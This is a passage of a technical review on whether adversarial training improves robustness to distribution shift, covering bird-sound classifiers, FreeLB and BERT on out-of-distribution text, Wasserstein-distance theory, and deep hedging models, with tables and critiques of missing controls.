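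Nobody can yet use the theory to predict how L-infinity training will affect a given image classifier, because it is hard to measure how separable an animal and its background are in real photographs. Moayeri and colleagues' mixed L-infinity results are compatible with the exceptions that Wang and colleagues found but don't confirm the explanation. Waterbirds would allow a partial test, since an experimenter can choose how often each kind of bird appears on its usual background and train image networks at several radii for each setting. Wang and colleagues leave experiments on such data to future work.

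## Adversarial training for sound, text and financial models

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, and many of the shifts were synthetic. Sound and text classifiers often face real shifts because their training and test data come from different sources. Trading models can be trained on simulated prices and then used in a real market.

### Bird calls in field recordings

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that typically capture one bird clearly. The test recordings come from microphones left running in the field, with background noise, varied equipment and several species calling at once. The seven test sets cover 21 to 132 species each.

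The networks receive each sound as a spectrogram, a grid that shows loudness by pitch and time. Heinrich and colleagues perturbed this grid with two kinds of one-step L-infinity attack. The output-space attack changes the spectrogram to raise the classification loss, while the embedding-space attack changes it to push the network's internal representation, or embedding, away from that of the clean recording. In both cases, the training loss is the sum of the loss on the clean recording and an equally weighted penalty for differences between the predictions for the clean and perturbed versions.

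They chose the budget on an eighth set of field recordings. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a network ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet is a version of it that classifies by comparing sounds with learned prototypes.

| Network and attack | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
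| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt, output-space | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding-space | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output-space | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The largest budget did slightly worse than 0.1 in three of the four rows, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The size of the budget matters surprisingly little, since even a budget of 0.001 gives at least two thirds of the best gain in every row.

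One likely reason is that the adversarial runs also perturbed the network's weights, by up to 0.5% of each layer's norm, and the ordinary runs didn't. On the seven test sets, ordinary networks kept about 99% of their score even under a ten-step embedding-space attack at 0.001. Yet training ConvNeXt against a one-step attack of that size gave it the full embedding-space gain. The weight perturbation or the extra loss term probably caused much of that gain, and a run with both but no input attack would have tested this.

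Heinrich and colleagues also didn't train with random spectrogram changes of equal size, so their experiment can't establish that the gains came from using worst-case changes to the input. The gains do come on top of some noise augmentation, because their ordinary training already mixes background and coloured noise into the recordings.

At a budget of 0.1, training with the output-space attack raised the average score on the seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. Training with the embedding-space attack raised it to 0.39 and 0.41, respectively. Scores on recordings from the Amazon improved most, rising with the output-space attack from 0.25 to 0.31 for ConvNeXt and 0.32 for AudioProtoPNet, while scores on the easiest test set hardly changed. Gains tended to be larger where the training and test sounds differed more, with rank correlations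 of 0.43 for the output-space attack and 0.75 for the embedding-space attack. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

The networks improved on shifted recordings but did not resist strong attacks at the radius used to train them. Under a ten-step output-space attack at 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, AudioProtoPNet kept roughly a third of its clean score, compared with a little over a fifth after ordinary training. At 0.05, every network kept less than a fifth. Adversarial training helped more against embedding-space attacks at 0.05, where AudioProtoPNet kept about 63% of its score, up from 20% with ordinary training.

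### Moving word embeddings instead of words

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but can't make a similarly small change to a word. Swapping one word for another may change the sentence's meaning, depending on the context, and checking that reliably takes a human reader. But language models first turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attack can change those numbers by any amount, however small.

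Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, built their training method on this idea. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real word, so the attacker has more freedom than one who must write text. The researchers assume that a small enough change preserves the meaning. For each batch, FreeLB works as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards, which gives gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. Store the weight gradient.
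3. Move the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back to an L2 size of at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ stored gradients, then update the weights once with their average.

PGD training uses only the final perturbation, while FreeLB uses the intermediate ones and so trains on a range of perturbation sizes. The random starting point has a typical length of $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, so with three steps, a third of the weight gradient comes from inputs perturbed only by random noise.

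FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a pretrained language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. One task has separate test sets for kinds of writing that are in the training data and kinds that are not. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.7% on the familiar kinds and from 83.4% to 84.6% on the unfamiliar ones. The nearly equal gains suggest that FreeLB improved the classifier overall but added little robustness to the change in kind of writing.

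### Accuracy on text from another source

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) tested larger shifts in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on text from one source, with three-step attacks on the embeddings, and tested it on text from another. The first four rows of the table give accuracy, and the last four give the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

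| Training text → test text | Ordinary | L2 radius 1 | L-infinity radius 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short expert film reviews → long lay reviews | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Long lay reviews → short expert reviews | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Telephone speech → letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Telephone speech → face-to-face speech | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Image captions → video captions | 89.5 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
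| Video captions → image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| News sentences → headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

Accuracy on film reviews and speech improved by one to two points, while accuracy on text from the training source changed by about half a point at most. This looks like a small but real gain in robustness to the shift. The similarity results are mixed. Yi and colleagues emphasise that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text narrowed, but in the shift from video to image captions, training with the L-infinity attack narrowed the gap by 0.9 points while lowering the score on image captions by 1.0.

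The text experiments used one radius for each norm. For a text of 128 tokens, with 768 values per token, the L-infinity radius allows an L2 change of at most 0.31, about a third of the L2 radius. But the two columns differ in norm as well as size, so comparing them doesn't show whether a larger budget is worse. Yi and colleagues varied the radius only on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell as the radius grew, much as Kireev and colleagues found. The text experiments also didn't include random perturbations of equal size, so tuned noise on the embeddings might have done as well as adversarial training.

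A more recent result suggests that the attack may not be essential. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a language system trained to judge an argument's logic separately from its content. A version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a version with a less compute-intensive penalty for inconsistent predictions, and the developers dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model. The comparison is between methods, so it doesn't show how the perturbation budget affects accuracy.

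### A theory of shifts within a bounded distance

Yi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that resisting small changes to each input should help on shifted data. They measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. The $W_\infty$ version counts only the longest move any example makes, under the plan that keeps that move as short as possible.

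Suppose the test distribution $P$ can be anything within distance $r$ of the training distribution $P_0$. Leaving the labels out of the notation, the worst expected loss is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}L(\theta,x+\delta)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, so training against the worst change to every input is the same as training for the worst distribution within that distance.

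A guarantee from limited data is harder. Suppose that moving each of $n$ training inputs by up to $2r$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ on average. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the worst expected loss within distance $r$ differs from the training loss by at most

$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ the number of values in an input and $D$ a bound on the L1 distance between any two inputs. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, and $D$ is nearly as large if the data may include both almost black and almost white images. At a radius of 8/255, the exponent is then about six million. A useful guarantee would need a number of training images with more than 20 million digits, so the bound says nothing about real image classifiers.

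The distance is also too small for most of the shifts in question. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover artistic renditions, which change most pixels. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C changes more than 40% of pixel values by over 8/255. Replacing short expert reviews with long lay ones isn't a small change to each input either, so the text results don't test the theorem.

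Their largest image result also warrants caution, because a low baseline probably inflates the gain. They report 36.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C after L2 training, compared with 15.0% for an ordinary ResNet-34. Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 39.2%, although it was only about two points better on clean images.

### One budget for the whole distribution

A $W_\infty$ budget sets the same limit on how far each example can move. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average over the examples, so an attacker can move a few of them a long way by moving the rest very little. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses this kind of average limit to train financial models.

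A bank that has sold an option, a contract whose payout depends on a future price, can lose money when that price moves. It can offset the risk by holding the underlying asset and adjusting the amount as the price changes, which is called hedging. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated price paths how much to hold at each step. The attacker changes $N$ training paths $X_n$ into $\hat X_n$ subject to

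$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}d(X_n,\hat X_n)^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the largest change to the price at any time on the path. Let $G_n$ be the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient along path $n$. For a small budget, the best attack moves that path by

$$m_n=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{G_n}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}G_n^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

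For example, if $p=2$ and four paths have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 5, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt7\approx2.65$. The attack moves the first three paths by $0.38\varepsilon$ and the last by $1.89\varepsilon$. This raises the average loss by about $2.65\varepsilon$, compared with $2\varepsilon$ if every path moved by $\varepsilon$. As $p$ grows, the moves become equal and the attack approaches the ordinary one.

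### Hedging with few training paths and in changed markets

He and colleagues first simulated a market in which volatility varies at random. They measured loss as the average over the worst outcomes. With 5,000 training paths, adversarial training against attacks on both price and volatility reduced the loss from 6.21 to 2.86 on new paths from the same distribution. With 20,000 paths the loss fell only from 2.20 to 2.11, and with 100,000 the two methods were almost equal, at 1.950 and 1.947.

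To test outside the training distribution, they changed the market's parameters by up to 10% in 100 random combinations. The results followed nearly the same pattern. Since most of the benefit also appears without a shift, adversarial training here seems mainly to prevent overfitting to a small dataset.

A larger shift gave a different result. For each of five companies, the researchers simulated prices with parameters fitted to the 250 days before 8 March 2020. They then tested the strategies on simulations whose parameters ranged over values estimated since 2008. The table averages the published losses over the five companies.

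| Training paths | Same market, ordinary | Same market, adversarial | Changed market, ordinary | Changed market, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.520 |
| 20,000 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.661 | 0.566 |
| 100,000 | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.638 | 0.545 |

With more data, the benefit of adversarial training almost disappears in the same market but roughly doubles in the changed market, from 0.05 to 0.09. More data from the old market contains no information about how the new one differs, and the ordinary strategies did worse in the changed market with 100,000 paths than with 5,000. This is better evidence than the 10% test that adversarial training can help with a shift itself.

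Results on real prices from March 2020 to September 2021 were similar. Adversarial training lowered the loss for all five companies, and the average fell from 0.275 to 0.218. However, the 300 test periods for each company overlap heavily, so there are far fewer than 300 independent tests. When the training simulations already used the wide range of parameters, adversarial training slightly raised the loss for every company.

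He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and chose among them on validation data. When they attacked only the price in the first simulated market, the best budget fell steadily from 0.3 with 5,000 paths to 0.01 with 100,000. With 100,000 paths, a budget of 0.1 gave a loss of 1.98 without an attack, compared with 1.92 for ordinary training. So larger budgets can do worse than ordinary training when there is plenty of data and no shift. For the changed markets, they report either one selected budget or an average over several, so it isn't clear whether a larger shift calls for a larger budget.

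The experiments didn't compare the attacks with random changes to the price paths of the same size, which might prevent overfitting just as well when data are scarce. Varying the market parameters at random is a partial control, and on real prices it gave an average loss of 0.299, worse than ordinary training with fixed parameters. But those variations differ from the attacks in both size and kind. The experiments also didn't include a version with the same limit for every path, so they can't show that the improvement came from sharing the budget across the distribution.
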